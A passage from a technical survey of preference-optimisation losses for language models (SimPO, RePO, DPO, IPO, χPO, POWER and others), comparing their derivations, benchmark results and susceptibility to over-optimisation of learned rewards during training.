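This leaves δ as the only setting apart from the learning rate. The loss is the limit of SimPO's at a large scale. Dividing a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum, so take SimPO's loss divided by γ. For every m it satisfies

max(0, δ − m) ≤ (1/γ) log(1 + exp(γ(δ − m))) ≤ max(0, δ − m) + (ln 2)/γ

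The gap between the two losses is widest at m = δ, where it equals (ln 2)/γ. That is 0.28 at γ = 2.5, comparable to δ itself, and 0.07 at γ = 10. As γ grows, the gap disappears and the rounded corner of the sigmoid loss becomes the sharp corner of the hinge. The gradient weights converge too, except exactly at the corner:

| Per-token margin m | SimPO, γ = 2.5 | SimPO, γ = 10 | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
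| δ − 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 1 |
| δ + 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0 |
| δ + 1 | 0.08 | 0.00005 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues state the limit for SimPO's gradient without first dividing by γ. This is wrong, because the gradient on every pair below the target grows in proportion to γ. Their proof relies on the Adam optimiser to rescale the gradients. Dividing by γ makes the result hold for any optimiser.

The experiments fit the derivation. With δ fixed, SimPO's scores rose as the scale went from 1 to 10 and levelled off near RePO's. In a 467-step run at δ = 0.4, 48% of pairs were past the target at step 200 and 58% at step 400, so the hinge gave them no gradient.

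### Benchmark results

The main comparison used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and pairs of responses sampled from that model. A stronger reward model than the one in SimPO's first experiments ranked the responses. Wu and colleagues call this setting Llama3-Instruct v0.2.

| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.0 | 23.6 | 22.4 |
| SLiC-HF | 33.9 | 32.5 | 29.3 |
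| DPO | 48.2 | 47.5 | 35.2 |
| DPO's margin with a hinge | 50.3 | 51.8 | 38.2 |
| SimPO | 55.6 | 49.6 | 33.6 |
| RePO | 57.7 | 51.1 | 35.2 |

On the length-controlled score, replacing the sigmoid with a hinge added 2.1 points both with the reference policy (48.2 to 50.3) and without it (55.6 to 57.7). If a hinge were especially prone to failure without the reference, it should have gained less there or lost points. On a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the hinge added 3.4 points with the reference and 1.2 without it. This difference slightly supports the idea that a hinge is more prone to failure without the reference, but the reference-free hinge still improved on SimPO.

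The ranking depends on the benchmark. On ArenaHard, the hinge loss with a reference policy beat RePO by 3.0 points on Llama 3 and by 5.1 on Gemma 2. RePO tied with ordinary DPO on Llama 3. ArenaHard doesn't correct for length, so longer answers may partly explain these results.

Gaps of two points are also close to the noise. Gorbatovski and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.8 points for length-controlled scores on models of this size, which don't include variation between training runs. When Jang and colleagues repeated the Llama3-Instruct v0.2 comparison, SimPO scored 50.7, DPO 46.6 and SLiC-HF 32.6. The order was the same, but SimPO's lead over DPO fell from 7.4 points to 4.1. DPO's score on Mistral-Instruct has varied even more, from 26.8 in *SimPO* to 25.4 in *IRPO* and 20.3 in *RePO*.

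Tuning may have put DPO at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues and Jang and colleagues both searched β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that values below that range worked best, with 0.003 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.005 for Mistral. They started from different SFT models, so these values may not carry over, but a wider search might have narrowed SimPO's lead.

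The largest gap in the table is between two reference-free hinge losses, with RePO scoring 24 points above SLiC-HF. SLiC-HF differs from RePO in summing log-likelihoods instead of averaging them and in adding an SFT term on the preferred response. The SFT term may lower its score more than the summing does. RRHF, another older method, uses a hinge on averaged likelihoods with δ = 0 and also adds an SFT term. In the runs by Jang and colleagues, RRHF and SLiC-HF had identical length-controlled scores of 32.6 in this setting, which suggests that the shared SFT term largely determined both. SLiC-HF's weak results in these tables are therefore poor evidence that dropping the reference does harm. Because RePO averages log-likelihoods, its strong results are also poor evidence that a loss on summed likelihoods can safely drop the reference.

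### Raising RePO's margin until quality falls

Wu and colleagues tested over-optimisation by training with δ at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, using GPT-4's win rates as a proxy for true quality. As δ increased, win rates on both Llama 3 and Gemma 2 rose and then fell, with the best length-controlled scores at δ between 0.4 and 0.6, while the average margin on the training pairs kept increasing. They call the decline reward hacking, which fits the broad sense of the term.

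A hinge loss without a reference policy can thus over-optimise even though its gradient becomes zero at a finite margin. A low enough target prevents this by stopping training in time. Lowering δ from 1.0 to 0.2 during training worked better than keeping it fixed, which suggests that strong pressure does more harm late in a run than early.

They also fitted the curve that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning, d(a − b·log d), but defined d as the average per-token margin instead of the square root of the KL divergence. The fit looked good, and they suggest that the margin could replace the KL divergence as a measure of over-optimisation, because it can be computed without a reference model.

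The fit is weak support for that, because a formula with two free constants can match most curves with a single peak, and the margin isn't a distance from the starting model. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of zero, but its margin depends on the starting model and may be negative, which leaves log d undefined. Two policies can also have the same margin on the training pairs and write very different text. The margin is still useful as a warning within one set-up, once a practitioner has found the level at which quality starts to fall.

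### The convex-envelope theorem

Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer the hinge. Let x be the score of the preferred response minus that of the other, and let the error count be 1 when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The convex envelope of a function is the largest convex function that never exceeds it. For x between −a and b, the envelope of the error count is

max(0, −x)/a

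The hinge is the convex envelope of the error count, meaning the largest convex function that never exceeds it. Any convex function below the error count is at most 1 at x = −a and at most 0 at x = 0, so between those points it can't rise above the straight line from (−a, 1) to (0, 0), which is the hinge. The hinge and the error count are both smallest for every x from 0 to b, so minimising the hinge also minimises the error count. The sigmoid loss isn't the envelope because it is above zero even for correctly ordered pairs.

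The theorem is correct for a single label, but training minimises an average over many labels, some of which conflict. The average of several envelopes is generally not the envelope of the average. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A to response B, x is A's score minus B's, and x lies between −1 and 1. The average error is 0.6 when x is negative and 0.4 when x is positive. Its envelope is 0.4 + 0.2·max(0, −x), which is lowest for every x from 0 to 1. The average of the separate envelopes is

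0.6·max(0, −x) + 0.4·max(0, x)

and this is lowest only at x = 0. Training on it gives the two responses equal scores, so the policy doesn't learn that most raters prefer A. The theorem's definition of an error hides the problem, because it counts a tie as correct for both groups of raters. By that standard, a model that gives every response the same score makes no mistakes at all.

RePO avoids this failure because it uses a positive δ, a case the theorem doesn't cover. With δ = 0.5, the average loss on the same pair is 0.5 at a tie and 0.4 at x = 0.5, so minimizing the loss ranks the pair correctly. The conflict reappears with three responses, where Gao and Zhou's example shows that the hinge loss can tie two responses even with a positive margin.

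The hinge and sigmoid losses are both already convex in the score, so neither has poor local minima there. Any local minima come from the neural network that produces the scores, and the envelope does not affect those. The theorem therefore does not explain why RePO is robust to poor local minima, contrary to what Wu and colleagues say, and RePO's results must have some other explanation.

### A controlled comparison

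Comparisons between preference losses often change several things at once, such as the starting model, the number of training stages and the effort spent on tuning. Gorbatovski and colleagues (ICML 2026) tried to hold these fixed. They started each method from the same SFT model, trained it on the same pairs and compared the methods at their best settings. They adapted methods that didn't fit this design. ORPO, for example, normally trains a pretrained model in one stage on an SFT loss plus a preference term. They moved the SFT loss into a separate first stage and gave the preference term an adjustable scale.

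That term is a sigmoid loss on the difference between the two responses' log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. Like SimPO, it averages over tokens and has no reference policy. The table compares SimPO and ORPO with the earlier DPO and IPO results, using GPT-4o's preference rates on Reddit summaries and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's ArenaHard scores.

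| Loss | Reference policy | Likelihood | Summaries (%) | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | summed | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | yes | summed | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | no | averaged | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | no | averaged | 90.2 | 20.9 |

The summaries show practically no difference. On ArenaHard, the reference-free losses lead by about two points, with intervals of about ±2 on each score. On Mistral 7B, SimPO led IPO by 22.3 to 15.9 on ArenaHard, but IPO led by 24.5 to 23.1 on the length-controlled AlpacaEval score. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the choice of score matters less than the pairwise form that all four losses share.

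The results count against the idea that dropping the reference generally ruins a policy. But they don't isolate the reference's effect, because both methods without a reference average over tokens, while both methods with one use sums. The design also treats SimPO as a method with a uniform reference and groups it with DPO, so it mainly compares likelihood ratios with odds. Training DPO on averaged log-ratios and comparing it with SimPO, both with a tuned δ, would separate the effect of the reference from that of averaging.

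One of their preliminary experiments helps explain the poor scores of older reference-free methods. Training an SFT model with only ORPO's preference term gave a length-controlled score of 24.1, slightly above DPO's 23.4. Adding back the original SFT loss lowered the score to 13.4. An SFT term may keep a policy near good text, but at that weight it also prevented most of the improvement.

### SLIME's anchoring terms

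SimPO can reduce its loss by making the preferred response less likely, provided that the rejected one falls faster. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, propose a reference-free loss with two terms against this, added to a per-token preference term:

- an anchor, −λ times the average log-likelihood of the preferred response, with λ = 0.1
- a penalty on tokens in the rejected response whose probability falls too low, which starts to grow at around 0.29 and rises steeply below that
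- a hinge multiplied by a sigmoid, so that the push on a pair weakens near a margin of 1 nat per token and ends at 1.5

SLIME's first term is SLiC-HF's cross-entropy regulariser with a small weight. Its second term keeps the model from unlearning grammar and partly correct reasoning that appear in rejected responses. Together they limit how far the likelihoods of the two responses in a pair can fall. DPO lacks such limits despite its reference policy, so both responses can become less likely under DPO too. SLIME's terms don't replace a KL penalty on the policy's own output, since they apply only to responses in the dataset.

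Afanasyev and Iov trained three small models and report these ArenaHard scores:

| Model | SFT | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

SimPO made Qwen3 worse than its SFT model and nearly destroyed Gemma3. This would be strong evidence against reference-free training if the runs had been well tuned, but each baseline used one fixed setting on all three models. SimPO's was a "scaling parameter" of 0.2. If that means β, it is about a tenth of the recommended value, and the gradient weight would still be around 0.27 when a pair was 5 nats per token past its target. Training would then keep widening the margin on almost every pair, so a collapse would be unsurprising. The result illustrates how much SimPO depends on its settings, but it is not a fair comparison with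 DPO.

The difference between SLIME and DPO is within the noise on two of the three models, and DPO is ahead on Llama. SLIME does better on MT-Bench, but that benchmark has only 80 questions, and Meng and colleagues found that it separates methods poorly. Removing the anchor lowered Gemma3's MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, a larger drop than removing any other part of the loss. Its ArenaHard score fell only from 13.1 to 11.1, still well above the SFT model, so the lack of an anchor alone can't explain SimPO's score of 0.7. The anchor seems to help SLIME even though the SFT term hurt ORPO, possibly because SLIME's anchor has a tenth of the weight of ORPO's SFT loss.

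### What may be doing the reference's work

None of these experiments repeats the run in which the RSO paper found reward hacking. That run used summed likelihoods and human comparisons of summaries from other models. SimPO and RePO differ from it in several ways, any of which could limit the damage from dropping the reference policy.

The evidence is strongest for averaging. When Meng and colleagues removed it and changed nothing else in the loss, the reference-free policy went from scoring well above DPO to scoring below it, and it produced long, repetitive text. Length is also the most likely explanation for RSO's result on Reddit summaries, so averaging might have prevented much of it. A moderate δ also matters, since both SimPO and RePO got worse when δ was too large.

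Short training is a plausible third factor. Wu and colleagues trained for one pass over about 60,000 pairs, at learning rates of 10⁻⁶ or less. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the sigmoid policies peaked after roughly one pass and collapsed over the next nine, with or without a reference policy. Runs that stop after one pass would end before most of that collapse.

The source of the pairs seems to matter less than the RSO and SLiC-HF results suggest. SimPO's lead over DPO was 6.4 and 3.8 points on two models trained on other models' responses, and 5.3 and 4.4 points on two trained on their own samples. Sampling from the model also isn't enough to make training safe. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* describes reinforcement learning in which all the training text came from the current policy, with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. The change in the policy from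 one update to the next kept growing, even with very tight limits on each update. When a penalty on entropy replaced the bonus, the 1-billion-parameter model trained well, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model didn't improve reliably. The paper attributes SimPO's stability to its fixed dataset and fixed margin. A policy that generates new samples at every step can find a response that the reward model overrates and be rewarded for it repeatedly, which can't happen when the pairs are fixed.

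High win rates don't rule out reward hacking, because they don't include the reward model's scores. In the Llama3-Instruct v0.2 runs, the training pairs were chosen using a reward model. A test like RSO's would score each policy's answers with that reward model and with an independent judge, then check whether SimPO or RePO, compared with DPO, raised the reward model's score more than the judge's. Without the reward model's scores, we can't tell whether RePO's 57.7 involved no hacking or a good deal of hacking on top of a real improvement.

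The benchmarks can also miss side effects. Jang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on other tasks before and after preference training. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 78.1% to 51.2% with DPO and to 56.6% with SimPO. On a set of logic puzzles, it fell from 10.9% to 7.2% with DPO and to 3.3% with SimPO. Accuracy therefore fell substantially with and without the reference policy, and neither loss consistently caused the smaller drop.

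Meng and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with SimPO, which raised its length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 51.1 to 72.4. GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model, scored 55.0. Human votes are the best check on AlpacaEval, and on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, the Gemma model moved from 36th place to 25th. SimPO did improve the model, but a rank of 25th is hard to reconcile with such a high score, so AlpacaEval probably exaggerated the gain. Wu and colleagues trained the same model with DPO and it scored 70.4, so the exaggeration probably isn't specific to losses without a reference policy.

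## Reward hacking in losses that keep the reference policy

Over-optimisation also occurs with losses that keep the reference policy, as Tang and colleagues found with all six GPO losses. How much the reference policy protects against it depends on β, the shape of the loss and the responses in the data.

### An early peak

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) with three losses and seven values of β, making 63 combinations. The losses were DPO's sigmoid, IPO's squared loss and the reference-normalised hinge that they call SLiC. Each model was trained for one pass over 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, and GPT-4 compared its summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-written ones.

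With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. Many of the largest model's runs did best a quarter of the way through the data, after about 180 updates, and then got worse while the KL divergence kept rising. The runs that peaked this early had wide KL budgets (small values of β) according to the paper's main text, but low budgets according to its appendix. The main text is probably right, since a policy moves faster when β is small.

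No pair had come up twice by then, so repeated exposure to the same labels can't explain the decline, though it might in the ten-pass runs of Agarwal and colleagues. The learning rate could still be a cause, since it reached its full value at update 150, shortly before the peak.

The hinge and sigmoid losses performed alike, and both also over-optimised on AnthropicHH with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. At the same β, IPO stayed closer to the reference and over-optimised less. With the largest model, its performance hardly declined. Tang and colleagues had found that IPO's squared loss restrains a policy more strongly at a given β, so the IPO runs may not have moved far enough from the reference to pass the performance peak. Among the model sizes, the 1-billion-parameter policies drifted furthest, and their performance began to decline almost immediately.

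The win rates fit d(a − b·log d), the curve Gao and colleagues had found for gold-model scores, but a parabola in d fits about as well. Adding a length penalty to DPO did not remove the decline, so length was not the only thing the policies over-optimised. With DPO and the hinge, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had much relation to the win rate, so the training logs would not have revealed the problem.

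### Both likelihoods can fall

Rafailov and colleagues also offer a partial reason why DPO often makes both responses in a pair less likely. SFT usually trains the reference policy on the preferred responses, so they resemble samples from it. The average of log(π/π_ref) over samples from π_ref equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive, so almost any change to the policy will lower the average log-probability of these responses. In their experiments, win rates improved while this decrease was small and dropped once it was large.

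One experiment used a small recurrent network to see where the lost probability goes, training it on a tree of choices with three options at each step. The network first imitated three example sequences and then learned from a single preference pair. With the sigmoid, squared and hinge losses, a large share of the probability ended up on sequences in neither the examples nor the pair. Repeated DPO runs moved different amounts of probability, as one would expect if the loss has many equally good solutions.

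Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call the freedom of both log-likelihoods to shift together likelihood underdetermination. Their diagnosis starts from an identity for the sigmoid loss, where z is β(u − u_ref):

−log σ(z) = −z/2 + ½[−log σ(z) − log σ(−z)]

The first term pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down with constant force. The bracketed term does not depend on which response was preferred. It is smallest at z = 0 and grows in both directions, so it keeps the difference in log-probability between the two responses close to its value under the reference policy.

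The bracket needs no label, so training could average it over any pairs of responses, including unrated ones. Standard DPO averages it only over the rated pairs, which creates the freedom. The average over all possible responses reaches its minimum only when the policy equals the reference.

Guo and colleagues prove that, if an optimum exists, this full version would restore the reference policy's odds between responses missing from the data, because their probabilities are all multiplied by the same factor. They also prove that the probabilities of responses that win more than they lose are multiplied by a larger factor, and those of responses that lose more by a smaller one. With a single labelled pair, the preferred response must therefore become more likely than under the reference, because otherwise every response would lose probability.

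The hinge loss splits similarly, but its label-free part is constant between z = −1 and z = 1. Extending that part to unrated text would restore restraint only after two responses had moved more than one unit apart.

Averaging over every possible text is infeasible, so the practical method, PRO, treats all unrated responses as a single combined response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the rated responses. For pairwise data, PRO amounts to DPO with added ties between each rated response and the combined one. If the real label and the two ties carry equal weight and β is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the preferred response's log-probability has risen by about 7.6 nats and the rejected one's has fallen by as much. This is close to the effect of Cal-DPO, which sets such targets directly.

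The approximation loses much of the guarantee about unrated text. Two responses with log-likelihoods of −50 have a combined probability of about 4 × 10⁻²², so the lump of all other responses has a probability of practically one before and after training. Probability can move from good text to bad within the lump without changing the loss. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that PRO doesn't distinguish between the lumped responses, but consider this less serious than the original problem because most of them start out extremely unlikely.

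In an experiment that trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on AnthropicHH, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, DPO's responses at β = 0.1 grew much longer during training and its win rate fell substantially. PRO's length and win rate stayed level at the same β. But KTO, which scores each response separately and shouldn't suffer from underdetermination, also doubled its response length, from 113.6 to 235.6, and its win rate fell by 6.6 points. Underdetermination is therefore not the only cause of growing length.

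On Mistral 7B, with the best β for each method, PRO scored 20.2 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 18.4. The difference was larger on IFEval (29.0 against 19.2), which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions.

Another test shows that β is not always the right parameter to adjust. After 99% of the preferred responses were removed from AnthropicHH, training on the rest with a version of PRO for single rated responses gave a win rate of 5.6%. Raising β tenfold or a hundredfold did not fix this, but raising the weight of the label-free term from 2.5 to 17.5 increased the win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% reached with the full data.

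### When a KL penalty is too weak

Suppose the reference policy gives some response a probability of one in a million, and training raises it to 10% while scaling everything else down in proportion. The KL divergence from the reference is only about 1.1 nats. But if a learned reward is wrong only for this response, its average error on the policy's outputs is 100 times its root-mean-square error on the reference's outputs.

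Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build on a bound for this amplification. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π|error| = E_ref[(π/π_ref)·|error|] ≤ √C · √(E_ref[error²]), where C = E_π[π/π_ref]

The constant C, about 10,000 here, measures how well samples from the reference cover the policy. It equals one plus twice the χ² divergence between policy and reference, so a penalty on χ² limits how unreliable a reward learned from the reference's samples can become. A small KL divergence does not limit this.

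The KL penalty can allow much larger departures from the reference policy than the χ² penalty. If rewards span a range R, the best policy under the KL penalty can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as the reference does. Under the χ² penalty, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

With a pure χ² penalty, the policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, which breaks the formula that turns a policy into an implicit reward. Huang and colleagues therefore add the KL penalty back. Their method, χPO, is DPO with log(π/π_ref) replaced by π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) and a cap on the difference between the two responses. At β = 0.05, a preferred response whose log-probability is 6 nats above the reference contributes 0.3 to z in DPO and about 20 in χPO before the cap, so the gradient on the pair vanishes much sooner in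 χPO.

They illustrate the benefit with four responses. With 100 training pairs, the reference gives them these probabilities:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.005 | 1 |
| c | 0.005 | 0 |
| d | 0.490 | 0 |

There is a 13% chance that 100 pairs sampled from the reference include neither b nor c. The example allows only two candidate rewards, the true one and one with b and c swapped, and the data then can't tell them apart. If training settles on the wrong one, the policies are:

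| Policy | Probability of a | Probability of c | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.26 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| DPO, β = 0.22 (its best) | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.47 |

DPO cannot match χPO here at any β. A small β moves too much probability to c, and a large β leaves too much on d. At β = 0.1, DPO also makes a and d, the two responses in the data, less likely than under the reference policy.

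The general theorem limits how far χPO's expected reward can fall below any other policy's. With n pairs, the gap is at most a multiple of √(C/n), where C is the other policy's coverage constant. The multiple grows exponentially with the range of rewards. DPO's known guarantees instead depend on the worst-covered policy that training could reach. The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a suitable β and pairs sampled from the reference policy. If preferences don't come from a single reward, no method can have a guarantee of this kind.

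Liu, Lu and colleagues proved that adding a cross-entropy (SFT) term to DPO limits over-optimisation, but Huang and colleagues point out that the proof relies on a convexity condition that language models don't satisfy. Without that condition, DPO with the SFT term fails on an example like the one above.

For a practical test, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge and three runs per setting:

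| β | Passes over the data | DPO win rate (%) | χPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 56.1 ± 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 48.0 ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 50.6 ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 52.8 ± 2.3 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 51.6 ± 0.8 |

The DPO column shows that a reference policy in the loss can do little to prevent reward hacking when β is small. χPO's results degraded far less with a small β or long training, but its best result is no better than DPO's. Like the squared loss, χPO mainly widens the range of settings that work. It also restrains the policy more than DPO does at the same β, so DPO might also have worked over four passes with a β above 0.05, which the experiment did not test.

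### One wrong label on a rare response

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, object that in the example by Huang and colleagues, the policy changes on responses that never appear in the data. Gradient descent would not make that change if each response had its own parameter. The objection is weaker for language models, because they share parameters across responses. But Rashidinejad and Tian also give their own example, which doesn't depend on this sharing.

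There are three responses, and the policy gives each a logit between 0 and 1. Response a has a true reward of 1, while b and c have 0. The policy starts out uniform. Of N training pairs, nearly all compare a with b, and each has a 1/N chance of comparing a with c instead. The proof then goes as follows:

1. The chance that exactly one pair compares a with c is at least 1/e, or 37%.
2. Under Bradley-Terry, the rater wrongly prefers c in that pair with probability σ(−1), or 27%. Both things happen together at least 9.9% of the time, however large N is.
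3. Suppose training has already found the best logits for a and b, which are 1 and 0. Only the logit of c is left to choose.
4. The only evidence about c is the wrong label. DPO's loss on that pair falls as c's logit rises, so the logit ends at its maximum of 1, whatever β is.
5. IPO wants c to be ahead of a by a positive margin. It can't achieve this within the allowed range, so it also ends at 1.

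The trained policy now gives responses *a* and *c* a probability of 42% each, whereas the best policy in the class would give *a* 58%. The trained policy is 0.08 nats from the starting policy and the best one is 0.12 nats away, so a KL penalty is larger for the best policy.

Rashidinejad and Tian call this Type I reward hacking. A poor response that is rare in the data looks good by chance, and the trained policy gives it too much weight. In Type II, a good response that is rare in the data looks bad by chance, and training takes away probability that the starting policy had rightly given it. Their examples give these average true rewards for DPO:

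| Case | Start | After DPO | Best in class | KL divergence from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I, uniform start | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Type I, start already best | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| Type II, start already best | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.12 |

In the first row, the policy still improves, so hacking there means that it improves less than it could have. In the other two rows, hacking damages the policy at divergences that no practitioner would find alarming.

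The Type II case also separates the reference from the shape of the loss. Here c is the good response, with a starting logit of 1, and the single wrong label says that a beat it. With a scale of 10, the four basic losses lead to these true rewards:

| Shape | Reference-normalised | Reference-free |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Hinge | 0.55 | 0.33 |

The normalised hinge stops once c has fallen by 0.1 relative to a, which leaves most of the starting policy intact. IPO with a strong penalty is similarly safe, and the proof that it fails covers only τ up to 1. The sigmoid loss keeps falling as a gains on c, so even a single label drives the policy to the limit, with or without the reference. The reference-free hinge stops only when a is ahead of c, so it removes all of c's initial advantage. In this example, then, the reference protects the policy only when the loss also has a finite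 target and the scale is large. At a scale of 1 or less, the normalised hinge does as badly as the others.

### A remedy without a reference policy

Rashidinejad and Tian's remedy for Type I, POWER, removes the reference. It looks for the policy that does best against the least favourable reward that still fits the data, and it replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus weighted by the inverse of response length. The resulting loss is

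log(1 + exp(−γ[m + 1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|])) − ηγ · log π(y_w | x)/|y_w|

where m is SimPO's difference in average log-likelihood per token. For responses of 300 and 400 tokens, the two added fractions differ by less than 0.001, so POWER is practically SimPO with no target margin and an SFT term of weight η.

The SFT term counteracts the wrong label. Response c won only one of the N pairs, so raising its logit gains little and takes probability from the responses that won the others. With 100 pairs, any η above 0.05 keeps c's logit at its minimum. Rashidinejad and Tian prove more generally that POWER competes with the best policy that the data cover well, even when other models wrote the responses.

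POWER still fails the Type II example, which dynamic labels are meant to fix. Each pair's label starts at full strength and drifts towards the value at which the pair would have no gradient. If a comparison is rare, the label reaches that value before the policy has changed much, and the pair loses its influence. The policy learns common preferences before their labels reach that point. The proof covers only the case where each response has its own logit and comparisons are repeated. When each pair is labeled only once, all comparisons are equally rare, so the theorem can't be used to decide which ones to distrust.

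They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on two sets of prompts, HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, with responses either from other models or from the starting model itself. These are length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2:

| Prompts and source of responses | Start | DPO | χPO | SimPO | POWER | POWER, dynamic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, other models | 8.0 | 18.5 | 11.1 | 25.4 | 29.6 | 31.5 |
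| UltraFeedback, other models | 4.8 | 22.5 | 13.2 | 24.4 | 23.7 | 27.0 |
| HelpSteer2, own samples | 33.4 | 40.9 | 42.1 | 43.2 | 43.5 | 47.2 |
| UltraFeedback, own samples | 33.4 | 44.2 | 44.3 | 43.2 | 46.9 | 49.0 |

With dynamic labels, POWER beat DPO by 4.5 to 13.0 points here and by 3.1 to 11.5 points on ArenaHard. The largest gain came with the smallest dataset, which had about 7,000 pairs from other models. POWER also kept or improved accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems, while SimPO's accuracy sometimes fell a lot. Like SimPO's scores, these results don't measure reward hacking directly, but they are evidence against the view that a loss needs a reference policy to be safe.

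### Does the χ² penalty fail too?

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that χPO is also misled by the wrong label, for β up to ⅓ in the second Type I case and up to 1 in the Type II case. This result and the guarantee by Huang and colleagues can both hold because they make different assumptions about the data.

The χPO theorem requires pairs sampled from the reference policy. In the second Type I case, the reference gives c a probability of 16%, so about 26 of 100 sampled pairs would compare c with a or b, and one wrong label could not decide the outcome. The failure occurs only if c appears just once in the dataset, so the pairs must have come from something other than the reference. The ratio π/π_ref then no longer measures how well the data cover the policy, and penalising it doesn't steer the policy away from responses with little evidence. Rashidinejad and Tian make the same point in a footnote.

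The benchmark scores fit this explanation. χPO matched or slightly beat DPO when trained on the starting model's own samples, and scored 7 to 9 points below it when trained on other models' responses. Hacking may not be the cause of the low scores, though, because both starting models in the latter settings were weak, and a penalty that keeps a policy close to a weak starting model also produces low scores. The ArenaHard results fit less well, since χPO scored 3.7 points below DPO in one of the two settings that used the model's own samples.

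The clearest case of reward hacking in the RSO result came from human comparisons of summaries that other models had written. Neither a KL nor a χ² penalty towards the SFT model comes with a guarantee on such data.

### How far the data let a policy move

Even with ideal regularisation, a limited number of comparisons supports only a limited departure from the reference policy. Aouad and colleagues (2026) combine two limits to show that the attainable gain grows as √min(log M, K). They model the true rewards of responses as independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

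A policy within K nats of the reference can gain at most σ√(2K) on average, even if it is chosen with every reward known. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses and provide no information about the rest. If a share p of responses is relevant to any given prompt, the best relevant response in the data exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

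With 64,000 comparisons and p at one in a thousand, this second limit is 3.1σ, so divergence beyond about 4.9 nats is useless. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit to only 3.8σ. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons gets within a constant factor of these limits, even when the labels are noisy.

The theorem predicts a plateau rather than a decline because its proxy gives any response without data the average reward, so the policy gains nothing by favoring such responses. Neural reward models and DPO's implicit reward don't default to the average in this way, which is why divergence can be harmful in practice and not just unhelpful. This difference also explains how a KL limit can be enough in the theorem's setting when Huang and colleagues find it too weak.

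Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N could reach with each model using up to 8,192 samples, or about 8 nats of KL divergence. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, log M explained 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M itself 57.1%. The data clearly rule out growth as fast as √M but barely distinguish √log M from log M. The experiments selected or reweighted samples and did not train any policies, so a real DPO run could waste more of its data than these curves suggest.

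The χPO theory leads to a similar budget. One of its recommended settings shrinks β in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. The cap of 1 + R/β on π/π_ref then grows as √n, and the KL divergence can't exceed the logarithm of that cap, or roughly ½ log n. A hundred times as much data therefore allows about 2.3 more nats. Under a KL penalty with the same schedule, the cap on log(π/π_ref) is R/β, so the same increase in data would raise it tenfold, for instance from 10 nats to 100, far more than the extra pairs could justify.
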